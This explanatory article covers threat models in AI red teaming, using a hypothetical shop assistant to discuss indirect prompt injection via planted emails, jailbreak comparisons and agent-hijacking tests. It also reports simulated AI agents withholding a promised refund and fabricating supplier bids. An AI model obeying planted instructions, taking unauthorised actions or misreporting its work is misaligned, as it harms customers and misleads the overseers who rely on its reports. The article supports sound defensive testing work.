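# Why machine-learning red-teaming results depend on the threat model: choosing which risks to test before deployment and after

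## What red teaming measures and what a threat model is

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find out how it fails. In machine learning, the target is usually a language model or a product built on one, and the attack is usually text. For example, a tester types requests that the developer wants the model to refuse, or hides instructions in a document that the product will read, then checks the output. By 2024, every major model developer claimed to do some form of red teaming, according to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator.

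Testers mostly find the failures they look for. A red-teaming result therefore means little until the reader knows whom the testers were imitating, what that person wanted, how much access and effort the testers allowed themselves, and what they counted as success. Security engineers call a description of these things a threat model. Two teams testing the same product under different threat models can reach opposite conclusions and both be correct.

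### Origins

The "red" in red teaming comes from Cold War military simulations in the United States, where red stood for the enemy and blue for the home side, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. The US military used the term as early as the 1960s, when its planners modelled Soviet behaviour. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the underlying idea back hundreds of years further, to warfare and religion.

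Computer security adopted the terms *red team* and *blue team*. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a red team as people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". Such authorisation came gradually. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes how the press and governments of the 1980s portrayed people who broke into computers as criminals. By 1998 the US Senate was inviting members of the hacker collective L0pht to testify on the need for stronger security, and over time many hackers were hired by companies to attack the companies' own systems.

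AI developers borrowed the term "red teaming" from computer security and use it more broadly. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models, with challenges that ranged from making a model give a wrong answer to a maths problem to making it reveal a fake credit card number. CSET points out that much of this is closer to stress-testing software than to breaking into it. Singh and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the word "attack", which practitioners sometimes use only for malicious behaviour and sometimes for any extreme or unexpected input. Some security people resent the broader usage, but it is useful because an AI product can do harm even when nobody is attacking it.

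### A support assistant, and the difference between a model and a system

A hypothetical online shop uses a language model as a customer support assistant that reads emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. The shop's figures are also invented. The assistant handles 50,000 conversations a day, and on average about 50 of them are hostile, meaning that a person or program is trying to get something they should not have. The hostile share, 0.1 per cent, is the base rate of attack. A real shop would not know this rate before launch and might have only a rough idea of it afterwards.

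The shop pays a developer for access to a language model. On its own, the model only takes in and produces text; it cannot access orders or move money. The system is everything the shop has assembled around the model: the standing instructions, the inbox, the order database, the function that pays refunds, and any checks between them.

One of those checks may be a guardrail, a separate filter or classifier that screens the model's inputs or outputs. For example, the shop might run a classifier on every outgoing reply and block any that contains another customer's home address. Guardrails can also fail. Ofcom gives the example of a team that gets past a content filter by misspelling its prompts, so the operator has to update the filter's list.

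Testing a model alone can miss risks that depend on how it is used or on the software around it. Microsoft's red team, which has attacked more than 100 AI products, therefore sorts its targets into models and systems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model poses much less risk when it helps with creative writing than when it summarises patient records. It also describes a video-processing product that relied on an outdated piece of ordinary video software. A specially made file could have given an attacker access to internal resources, whatever the AI model did. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two levels by attacking one openly available model, GPT-OSS-20B, first by itself and then inside an agent, a program that lets a model plan and use tools. Prompts that worked against the model by itself did not reliably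 work inside the agent, and some flaws appeared only in the agent.

### Threat models

A threat model for the shop might describe a scammer who has an ordinary email account and a free afternoon, wants a refund for an order they never placed, and succeeds if the assistant issues the refund. Changing any part of this description changes the test. A dishonest employee with access to the standing instructions calls for a different test, and so does a competitor who wants the customer list. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning similarly classifies them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the threat model a formal, probabilistic definition.

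Indirect prompt injection is an especially important attack to consider for an assistant that reads email. In this attack, an outsider plants instructions in content that an AI system reads while working for someone else. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a scammer who emails someone whose AI assistant summarises their inbox. The message contains a hidden instruction telling the assistant to show its user a malicious link. The scammer never talks to the assistant, and the victim has done nothing unusual. The attack works because language models often have trouble distinguishing the instructions they should follow from the material they should only process.

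A threat model can include people who mean no harm. Microsoft's testers also play ordinary users who run into trouble by accident, and in one set of exercises they played people in distress to see how a chatbot would respond to talk of grief or self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a harmful reply is probably worse when an ordinary user receives it than when a malicious user does, yet most research assumes an attacker. Testers have less experience with ordinary users than with attackers, and one practitioner told Singh and colleagues, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

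### Judges and attack success rates

Red teams usually summarise their results with the attack success rate, the share of attack goals judged to have been met. If the shop's testers set 200 goals, each a refund that the assistant ought to refuse, and obtain 8 of them, the rate is 4 per cent. The rate depends on how many attempts the testers allow themselves at each goal, since they may fail on the first attempt and succeed on the fiftieth.

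A judge, which can be a person, a program or another model, decides which goals were met. For refunds, the judge can be a simple script that checks the shop's accounts for a payment that should not be there. Text is harder to judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a request for fake news with an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. A program that searches for phrases of refusal finds none and records a successful attack, but a human reader may well see no possible harm in the answer.

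Such disagreements change the measured attack success rate. When Wan and colleagues applied eight automated judges to the same 520 responses from one model, the rate was 1.9 per cent according to one judge, 7.7 per cent according to another, and 5.0 per cent according to the human annotator's labels. Often there is no stated standard for resolving these disagreements. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, 23 did not define harmfulness.

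### Showing that a failure can happen, and estimating how often

People run red-teaming exercises for two purposes, and a result that serves one may be useless for the other.

The older purpose of red teaming is to show that a failure is possible. If a tester gets the shop's assistant to pay a refund into a stranger's account, and can do it again, the shop knows the failure is real and can start fixing it, however unusual the attack was.

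Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming traditionally supplied qualitative information about weak points, but researchers now increasingly use attack success rates to claim that one system is safer than another or that a fix has worked. They compare this with a clinical trial. If 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40 per cent on the old one, those figures accurately describe the trial. But doctors want to know whether the new treatment is better for patients outside the trial, and to claim that it is requires an argument that the trial measured the right thing in the right people.

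The same applies to the shop. Multiplying the 4 per cent from the test by 50 hostile conversations a day gives a forecast of two wrongful refunds daily. That forecast holds only if the testers' 200 goals, and their skill in pursuing them, resemble what the 50 hostile visitors will actually try. Usually there is no reason to expect this. Testers tend to pursue attacks that look likely to work, which helps them find faults but makes their results a poor basis for estimating rates.

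Red-teaming results also depend on chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. One harmful reply is therefore not enough to estimate how likely another is. Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias by sending each prompt 50 times and labelling the people in the pictures by hand. Repeating the prompts let the team measure how often a result occurred, but only for those prompts.

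Estimating how often a harm occurs is closer to the purpose of a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts that testers put to every model so that the scores are comparable. Red teamers adapt their attacks to the target as they go. Ofcom lists this flexibility among the method's main advantages and the difficulty of comparing results among its limits. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a clean result on a benchmark of modest size can be strong evidence about a common kind of harm, but that no benchmark of feasible size gives the evidence required for sufficiently rare harms.

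### What published exercises looked like

Much of the published work left its purpose vague. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers and six well-known exercises, including the tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some teams had a specific worry, such as national security, but more often the brief was to find "harmful" behaviour, in the hope that an open instruction would produce varied attacks. Some testers with limited time instead kept returning to the same risk because they could easily get harmful outputs there.

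Time and access varied just as much. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task and could reach the model only through its public interface. Two developers reported red teaming for six or seven months before release. Some experts received versions of a model without its safety guardrails. In the papers, one attacker could only type prompts, another could tamper with the training data, and a third had the computing power to search automatically for text that breaks the model.

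Disclosure was uneven too. Three of the six exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour found, and one team released its full set of 38,961 attacks. All six turned up problems, but none ended in a decision to withhold the model. The survey covers only what companies chose to make public, so their internal practice may have been more orderly. Its main practical product was a list of questions for future teams, including whether an exercise is meant to illustrate a few possible flaws, look for a broad range of them, or assess the risk of a specific one.

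Red-teaming practices still varied two years later. In a follow-up, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 228 exercises and automated methods. They found that the instructions given to testers differed along thirteen dimensions, including length, the breadth of the risk and whether they defined harm. Some teams published their instructions in full, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and some mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions. The researchers then ran 22,500 simulated attacks, varying the instructions but keeping the attacking model and its method the same. Instructions that included examples were associated with higher attack success rates, and instructions that explicitly defined harm with lower ones. An account of how a team reached its result should therefore include the wording of its instructions.

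### One assistant, two threat models

The shop will have to make such choices more than once. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry development platform divides the evaluation of an AI application into three phases, which fit the shop well enough. First, the shop compares candidate models and chooses one before most of the assistant is built. Then it tests the assembled system before release, with the inbox, the order database and the refund function connected. After release, it monitors real conversations and repeats its tests on a schedule, because both the system and its attackers change.

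Suppose the shop has reached the second phase, and its testers begin by playing rude customers, the people the support staff complain about most. In 200 conversations, they swear at the assistant, threaten bad reviews and demand money that the refund policy does not allow. An attack succeeds if the assistant insults the customer or pays against policy. None of the 200 attacks succeeds.

The following week the testers play an outsider who never speaks to the assistant. They send 200 emails that land in the correspondence about real customers' orders, each containing instructions to redirect a refund. An attack succeeds if money reaches the outsider's account. In 24 of the 200 cases (12 per cent), the assistant reads the email while working through a customer's case, treats the planted instructions as part of its job, and pays. The shop has changed nothing between the two tests. Its guardrail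 for abusive messages is running throughout, but it lets every planted email through because they are all polite.

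## How to write a threat model and choose which risks to test

The shop's two tests gave 0 and 12 per cent because the testers played different people with different aims. A team that wants to compare or repeat such results has to write down those choices before testing. Chouldechova and colleagues offer a definition precise enough to show what a success rate measures, and Microsoft's red team has published the scheme it uses to describe attacks and decide which ones matter.

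### Success criteria, goals and conditions

Chouldechova and colleagues write a threat model as three parts, (s, D, C).

The success criteria, s, are a rule that takes an attacker's goal and the system's response, and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. For the shop, s might return 1 whenever the assistant pays a refund that the shop's policy does not allow. Where a company policy defines bad behaviour, s amounts to an expert's ruling on whether the response broke the policy. Chouldechova and colleagues call s an "oracle" because it stands for the correct verdict, which testers usually cannot consult. The judge that testers use instead can be wrong.

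D is a probability distribution over attackers' goals. It describes how often attackers pursue each goal. Some of the shop's fraudsters will claim that a parcel never arrived, and others will want money for an order that never existed. The testers' list of 200 goals is a sample meant to represent D.

C stands for the conditions: what the attacker knows, what access and tools they have, how long they keep trying, and what method they use. These include whether the attacker can practise on the target itself or has to develop the attack on a different model and hope it also works on the target.

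Together the three parts define a quantity that Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability. For a single attempt at each goal it is

α = Pr[ s(response; goal) = 1 ], for a goal drawn from D and an attack made under C.

α is the chance that an attacker of this kind achieves a goal typical of such attackers. Nobody can observe α directly. The attack success rate estimates it, as a poll of 1,000 voters estimates the opinion of a country. The estimate can be wrong because of chance, because the testers' goals do not resemble D, or because the judge's verdicts differ from s.

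Chance is the easiest of these to handle. If the 200 goals were a random draw from D and the judge were perfect, 8 successes would give the usual 95 per cent interval for α of about 2 to 8 per cent. That interval does not account for a poor match between the goals and D. Suppose 100 of the goals concerned parcels that supposedly never arrived, and the assistant paid 7 of them. The other 100 concerned orders that never existed, and it paid 1. The overall rate is 4 per cent, but the same results imply a rate of 6.4 per cent if nine in ten real fraudsters use the parcel story, and 1.6 per cent if only one in ten does.

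A precise rule can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any program could apply that rule without error, but the resulting rate would be unrelated to safety.

### Working back from the harm

The definition specifies what testers are measuring but gives them little help in finding something worth measuring. Bullwinkel and colleagues address that second problem with what they call an ontology, developed from more than 80 operations. It is a standard list of parts for describing any attack or failure: the system, the actor, the tactics, the weakness and the impact.

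For the planted email in the shop's second test, the system is the whole assistant, including the inbox and the refund function. The actor is an outsider with an email account. Tactics are the broad stages of the attack, and under them Microsoft's team records techniques (here, indirect prompt injection) and procedures, the exact steps someone else would need to reproduce the result. The weaknesses are that the model treats text in an email as an instruction and that the refund function accepts a new account number without checking it. The impact is that a stranger receives a customer's money.

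Impact comes last in the scheme, but Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting there and working backwards, because testers who start from a real harm are more likely to find something that matters. Starting from "a stranger receives a customer's money", the shop can list several routes: talking the assistant into it, planting an email, changing the account details on an order, or stealing an employee's password, which involves no AI. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers take the easiest route and that AI red teams often ignore the easier ones. Their examples include researchers who study jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to break its own safety rules) without asking whether the attacker could have found the same content with a web search.

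Several of the Microsoft team's lessons help shorten the list. A small model that cannot read base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, cannot follow malicious instructions written in it, so testing for them wastes time. More capable models need more tests. In Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the larger models generally followed users' instructions better, which may also have made them easier to jailbreak. So the shop should revisit its list whenever it changes its model.

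The team also recommends trying simple attacks first. Methods that search mathematically for text that breaks a model take a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model, and in Microsoft's experience basic techniques often work as well. One model that accepted images and text usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when testers put the instructions on top of a picture. If the shop's customers can send photographs of damaged goods, images belong in C.

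No defence stops every attacker, so Bullwinkel and colleagues aim only to make an attack cost more than it earns. A check that takes a scammer a day to get past is probably enough to protect a £40 refund, but it would not protect the customer list, which is worth more.

The two schemes can be combined. The impact becomes s, and the actor and tactics supply most of D and C. The weakness has no counterpart in (s, D, C) because testers usually discover it during the test, but engineers need to know it to fix the problem. The ontology doesn't record how often attackers pursue each goal, so a team that used it alone could fully describe a failure but would have no basis for estimating its rate.

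### Four threat models for the support assistant

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests asking about each area before testing, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The shop's answers might look like this.

| Threat model | Who is involved | Goals or situations (D) | Access and effort (C) | Testers count a case when (s) |
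|---|---|---|---|---|
| False refunds | A customer with a real account | Money for parcels that did arrive, or for orders that never existed | Email only, one afternoon, up to 20 messages | The shop pays a refund that its policy does not allow |
| Planted instructions | An outsider who never talks to the assistant | Other people's refunds, or their addresses | Can email the shop, has not seen the standing instructions | Money or customer data reaches the outsider |
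| Harm without an attack | An ordinary customer asking in good faith | The usual run of questions, including some from upset customers and some about faulty goods | One normal conversation, no tricks | The customer loses money the shop owes them, or receives unsafe advice |
| Acting beyond the task | The assistant, with no attacker present | Routine cases where an unauthorised step would save money or close the case sooner | Every tool the shop has connected | The assistant takes an action nobody authorised, or reports one it did not take |

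Versions of the first and last rows have already occurred in real and simulated shops. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on Claudius, an AI model that Anthropic and the company Andon Labs put in charge of a small office shop. Claudius consistently refused requests for illegal or sensitive products, but customers could talk it into giving discounts and free goods. It would have scored well on a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests, but that test would not have revealed how it lost money.

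The fourth row treats the software itself as the adversary. Sinha and colleagues note how far this departs from ordinary security practice and compare it to planning for an insider threat, such as a dishonest employee. In 2025 they judged that misaligned systems, which act against their developers' intentions, had so far posed very little risk. Later simulations give a shop more reason to test for it. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a simulated year in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then did not pay, explaining that "every dollar matters". According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), a later model earned a record average balance of $11,182 in the same kind of simulation while fabricating supplier bids. TechRepublic cautions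 that a simulation does not prove the model would do this in a live business. But the goal in these runs was profit, so the shop should check whether its own standing instructions tell the assistant to keep refund costs down.

The shop can know D fairly well before launch only for the third row, because a random sample of its years of support emails shows what ordinary customers ask. It has no record of attacks on an assistant that does not exist yet, so the goals in the other rows start as guesses. Sinha and colleagues advise basing attacker profiles on threat intelligence and the system's own records, and updating them often.

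### Ranking the risks

The shop cannot test everything equally, so it has to rank these four risks with little information. It can use rough categories, which are acceptable even in much more serious settings. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced AI models, reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets developers express a risk in words, such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, or as ranges of percentages and euros.

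The likelihood of a harm depends first on how often the situation arises. The shop guesses that 45 of its 50 or so hostile conversations a day will involve false refunds and 5 will involve planted instructions. If the assistant makes a harmful mistake in 1 in 10,000 of the other 49,950 conversations, which are ordinary, about 5 customers a day will be harmed. Fraudsters would have to succeed in 5 of their 45 attempts, or 11 per cent, to cause as many incidents.

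For deliberate attacks, *AI security testing*, from the security non-profit OWASP, assumes that attackers already know the available techniques, so likelihood depends on access. The likelihood is high wherever attackers can type to the system directly. For planted instructions, it depends on whether attackers can get their text into the material the system reads without anyone noticing. Anyone can email the shop, so it should treat both routes as open.

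Severity depends on what the shop is protecting. Microsoft advises listing assets first, including less obvious ones such as users' trust and the correctness of answers. A false refund costs the shop the price of one order, while a planted email that works once may work again on thousands of other customers' cases.

Reversibility is whether the shop can undo the damage. The shop can correct a wrong order record from its logs and pay a customer it wrongly refused, but it cannot recall a leaked home address or undo a burn to a customer who kept charging a damaged battery on the assistant's advice. OWASP includes irreversibility in its severity ranking for AI agents and warns against dismissing rare, high-impact outcomes just because testers seldom see them.

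That warning is a reason not to rank risks by likelihood times severity, since a small enough guess at likelihood can give any disaster a low score. A safer rule is to put risks that could cause serious and irreversible harm first, whatever their likelihood, and to use likelihood to order the risks within each group.

| Order | Threat model | How often it arises | Severity | Can the shop undo it? | First useful test |
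|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted instructions | About 5 emails a day | High, because one email can work on many cases | Rarely | Simplified version when choosing a model, full test on the assembled system |
| 2 | Harm without an attack | 49,950 conversations a day | Usually low, occasionally an injury | Money yes, injury no | When choosing a model, with old customer questions |
| 3 | Acting beyond the task | Any conversation, at an unknown rate | Depends on the assistant's permissions; one fault may recur in every similar case | Usually, if the logs are complete | When choosing a model, in a simulated shop |
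| 4 | False refunds | About 45 attempts a day | Low, the price of one order | Sometimes | Simplified version when choosing a model, full test on the assembled system |

The order of the first two rows depends on a guess that the shop should write down. If one in a hundred of the assistant's harmful mistakes could injure someone, 5 such mistakes a day would produce one dangerous answer every 20 days. Planted emails would succeed that rarely only if 99 per cent of them failed. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model given untrusted text may produce any output, so before testing, the shop has no grounds for expecting the assistant to resist that well. If testing later shows that it does, the two rows should be swapped.

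False refunds rank last, although the support staff would probably have mentioned them first. Shostack + Friends, a threat-modelling consultancy, warns on its blog that teams that prioritise too early pick the threats that come to mind first, stop looking once they have found a few that seem important, and never go back to the ones they ignored. The shop should therefore finish its list before ranking it, and keep the low-ranked rows. Testers start with the highest-ranked risks but still test for false refunds, which takes little effort because a script can check the accounts.

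### What each phase can test

The shop cannot always test risks in order of rank. For example, it can't find out whether a planted email triggers a refund until it has built the refund function. The table below lists the question that testers can answer about each risk in each phase. As they answer each question, they replace it with the result, the date, and the version of the threat model they used.

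| Risk | Choosing a model | Assembled system, before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Does the model obey instructions found in a sample email? | Does a planted email lead to a payment or a leak, and which check stops it? | What new kinds of planted email arrive? |
| Harm without an attack | How often does the model answer old customer questions wrongly? | Does the assistant find the right order and policy before answering? | What do complaints and corrected cases have in common? |
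| Acting beyond the task | Does the model take unauthorised steps in a simulated shop? | Does it do so with the shop's own tools and test accounts? | Do the logged actions match what customers and staff asked for? |
| False refunds | Does the model keep to a refund policy in its instructions? | How many of the testers' goals end in a payment? | How many wrongful refunds do the accountants find? |
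| Not yet on the list | What can this model do that the last one could not? | What can people who did not build the assistant make it do? | Which incidents fit none of the rows above? |

Ahmad and colleagues describe a similar trade-off at OpenAI. Testing a model before the developer adds safety measures gives early information about its abilities, but not about how safe the finished product will be. A pre-release version with all its filters may still lack the account bans and incident response that the released product will have. Testers can examine the full set of protections only after release, when people are already using the product.

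Some cells will stay empty because a test costs too much or nobody has the skills to run it. OWASP recommends reporting untested threats as separate findings. Otherwise a manager who sees four good results may not realise that a fifth test was never run. The shop also needs conventional security tests of its database and mail server, which none of these rows covers. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) treats that infrastructure as one of four areas to examine, alongside the model, its implementation and its behaviour in use.

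### Narrow and open-ended testing

The table needs its last row because the other four contain only what the shop has already thought of. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, think this limitation affects the whole field. Red teaming began, they say, as a way to question an organisation's assumptions, and AI developers have reduced it to a search for flaws in finished models. They would start before there is anything to attack, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue through seven stages until the system is retired. They are most concerned about failures that arise when models, people and their surroundings interact, including slow changes in how people behave. At the shop, customers might learn from one another which complaints the assistant always settles, and begin to make them. The shop would lose money, but a tester who examined any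 single conversation might see nothing wrong.

Sinha and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice, that red teams should make the threat model as specific as possible and "adhere to it closely". A system has far more possible faults than any team has time to look for, and testers without a clear adversary in mind may spend that time on attacks that nobody would attempt. Sinha and colleagues used an earlier review to compare 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on conventional security, and found no AI paper that reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the red team and its client agree on scope and rules. More recent guidance includes one. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) has eight phases, and the first three (planning, reconnaissance and mapping the attack surface) come before any attack.

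Both papers recommend that testers examine whole systems and that AI red teams learn from computer security. Sinha and colleagues also allow speculative threat models if they have some basis in reality. The papers still disagree about how much time testers should spend working without a threat model.

The best argument for setting aside some time for open-ended testing is what it has found. When OpenAI's outside testers tried the speech feature of its GPT-4o model, the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's own voice. A threat model built around an attacker would probably have missed this, since the imitation was unintentional. Open-ended testing of the image generator DALL-E 3 exposed gaps in its handling of misleading images, sexual content and self-harm, and OpenAI then built automated tests for some of these gaps. But these are a company's examples of its own successes,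 and Ahmad and colleagues do not report how many hours of exploration found nothing, so the examples cannot show how much exploration is worth doing.

Testers with an open brief and little time may keep returning to whatever harm is easiest to produce. Finding no faults is also weak evidence that a system is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that faults often go undetected, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources.

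It is sensible to do both targeted and open-ended testing, and to reserve part of the budget for the open-ended work, because teams that are running late cut work without a defined target first. The EU's code requires its signatories to include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. The code covers developers of the most advanced models, but the same reasoning applies to a shop. Developers may be doing less than this in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' published safety plans, and one developer scored 7 per cent on the criterion for searching for unknown risks. Its plan mentioned red teaming but gave little detail about the method or the expertise needed.

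No source gives a tested figure for the share of time to spend on exploration. The shop might start with one day in five and adjust that according to what the explorers find. The explorers should include people who did not build the assistant, and they should keep notes on what they tried so that the shop can tell whether they explored widely or kept trying similar things.

They bring back an example rather than a rate, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of work from their measurement requirements. If the failure looks serious, the shop writes an s, a D and a C for it, adds a row to the table, and measures how often it happens. Some protections don't depend on foreseeing the attack. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* says that nobody can anticipate every misuse and recommends designs that also limit the damage. A daily cap on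 refunds to newly added bank accounts would reduce losses from planted emails, false claims, and some tricks that no tester has imagined.

### Who decides what counts as harm

Feffer and colleagues call a risk "consentive" when people agree on the danger whatever the context, and "dissentive" when people disagree about what the harm is or how much it matters. Paying a stranger is a consentive risk, because everyone at the shop agrees it is a failure. They may not agree about a curt, one-sentence reply that correctly tells a grieving customer the return period has ended, which would make that risk dissentive. Feffer and colleagues place real cases on a spectrum between the two.

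A result can be meaningless if the threat model doesn't define what counts as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, written to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. One of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Depending on the model, between 31 and 52 per cent of the prompts "succeeded" without any attack. The study also reported that one attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on political prompts, despite OpenAI's ban on such use. When Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political prompts with OpenAI's policy, they found that answering one would clearly break it, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

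The organisation that commissions the test usually decides which risks to test. Sinha and colleagues give it the job of setting the scope and priorities, with advice from the red team. At OpenAI, internal staff generally choose the first areas to test, and outside experts then refine or widen them. Ahmad and colleagues explain that when a tester finds something troubling that no policy covers, the company must decide whether to write a new policy or change how it wants the model to behave. They acknowledge that outside testers and the company may expect different things.

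This arrangement puts responsibility on the people who can fix the product, but it also lets a company define harm in a way that makes its results look better. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to include the communities that use a system, because groups differ in how they experience it and what they consider harmful. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues for large public exercises but concedes that few people have tried to put them into practice. Specialists can also help. Microsoft's team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for conversations with distressed users, including examples of acceptable and risky replies and a scale of possible harms.

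The shop's written refund policy settles most cases about money, and its lawyers can say whether a discount the assistant promised by mistake is binding. To decide which curt replies to upset customers are harmful, the shop should consult some customers as well as its managers, and write the rule before seeing any results so that nobody can adjust it to improve the score. If the two groups still disagree, the shop can report both verdicts. Suppose the managers call 6 of 200 replies harmful (3 per cent) and a panel of customers calls 22 harmful (11 per cent). Neither group has made a mistake, because they are applying different standards. Averaging the two rates would give 7 per cent, which matches neither standard.

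## How attempts, attacker skill and scoring change the attack success rate

Attack success rates can differ by far more than the managers' and customers' rates did, even when the assistant is the same and everyone agrees about what is harmful. Testers who make 100 attempts at each goal will usually meet more goals than testers who make one, and skilled attackers will usually meet more than beginners. An unreliable judge can also count failed attacks as successes.

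### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent, so the result of one does not affect the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 2 per cent chance of success for every goal, a test with one attempt per goal gives an attack success rate of about 2 per cent. A test with 100 attempts per goal, which counts a goal as met if any attempt succeeds, gives 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. The second rate is higher because of the aggregation rule, which turns several attempts at one goal into a single success or failure.

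The rise is this steep only if every goal is equally hard. If attacks always succeed on 2 per cent of the goals and never on the others, the success rate is 2 per cent whether the attacker makes one attempt or 100. Most systems probably fall between these two cases. Each row of the table below starts from the same single-attempt success rate.

| How the 2% arises | 1 attempt | Any of 10 | Any of 100 |
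|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal succeeds 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Half the goals succeed 4% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 17% | 49% |
| One goal in ten succeeds 20% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| One goal in fifty always succeeds, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A single-attempt success rate of 2 per cent can mean a rate anywhere from 2 to 87 per cent over 100 attempts. Putting an average rate into the formula gives the top of that range. To find where a system falls in the range, testers have to attempt each goal repeatedly and count its successes separately.

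Treating attempts as independent is also an approximation. An attacker will do better than the formula predicts if they learn from each refusal, and worse if the shop locks their account after three suspicious messages.

The right aggregation rule depends on the threat model. The shop expects about 5 planted emails a day, or about 100 in 20 days. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of working, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one works. The security team will want that figure if a single success could expose the customer list. An accountant forecasting losses will want the average number of successes instead, which is 100 × 2 per cent, or two.

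Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the term "attack success rate" hides this choice, because it sounds like the share of attacks that succeed but means the share of goals met. They reanalysed a published comparison of two ways to jailbreak Llama 2 13B-Chat, an openly available model from Meta. GCG searches mathematically for text to add to a request, while Generation Exploitation samples the model's answers under many settings. The original study concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective, reporting a success rate of 89 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for GCG.

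But the two methods had very different numbers of chances. GCG ran for 500 search steps on each request and then got one response from the model. Generation Exploitation collected 8 responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. A request that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given GCG 392 chances, using the texts it produced during its search. We can't tell from the published rates which method is better, and their reanalysis doesn't show that GCG is.

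They also reran part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, collecting 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. One setting was temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. With one response per request, the success rate stayed at about 20 per cent at all but the highest temperatures. When a request counted as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had almost none. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average for a single response, but the small chances added up over 49 attempts.

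Their third example is a larger study that compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. It counted a jailbreak as successful if any of about 50 attempts worked, but it sent the unmodified requests only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unmodified requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B Chat, at a high temperature, the success rate was 83 per cent. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88 per cent on that model, and most of the others were below 60 per cent. The gap between 83 and 88 means little because the two teams used different judges, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent power may have come from repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new method scored over many attempts first show that it beats repeating the unmodified request.

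### Attacker skill

The formula takes p as given, but p depends on the attacker as well as the system. CAISI's *Technical Blog*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured how much difference new attacks make. The tests targeted an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) and used AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated settings in which an agent encounters planted instructions while carrying out a user's task. In the simulated office, the strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11 per cent of the time.

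CAISI's staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others, so an attack that worked only on the tasks it was developed on would have scored badly. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, messaging and banking settings, which suggests that a real attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

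The team tested repetition separately, using five malicious tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. The average success rate was 57 per cent with one attempt and 80 per cent with 25. If each attempt had been independent, with a 57 per cent chance of success, almost every attack would have worked at least once in 25 attempts, so some must have been much harder than the average suggests. Success rates varied widely between tasks. Attacks often got the agent to download and run a malicious program, but less often got it to steal a large amount of data. CAISI argues that the data theft still deserves attention because a success would do so much damage.

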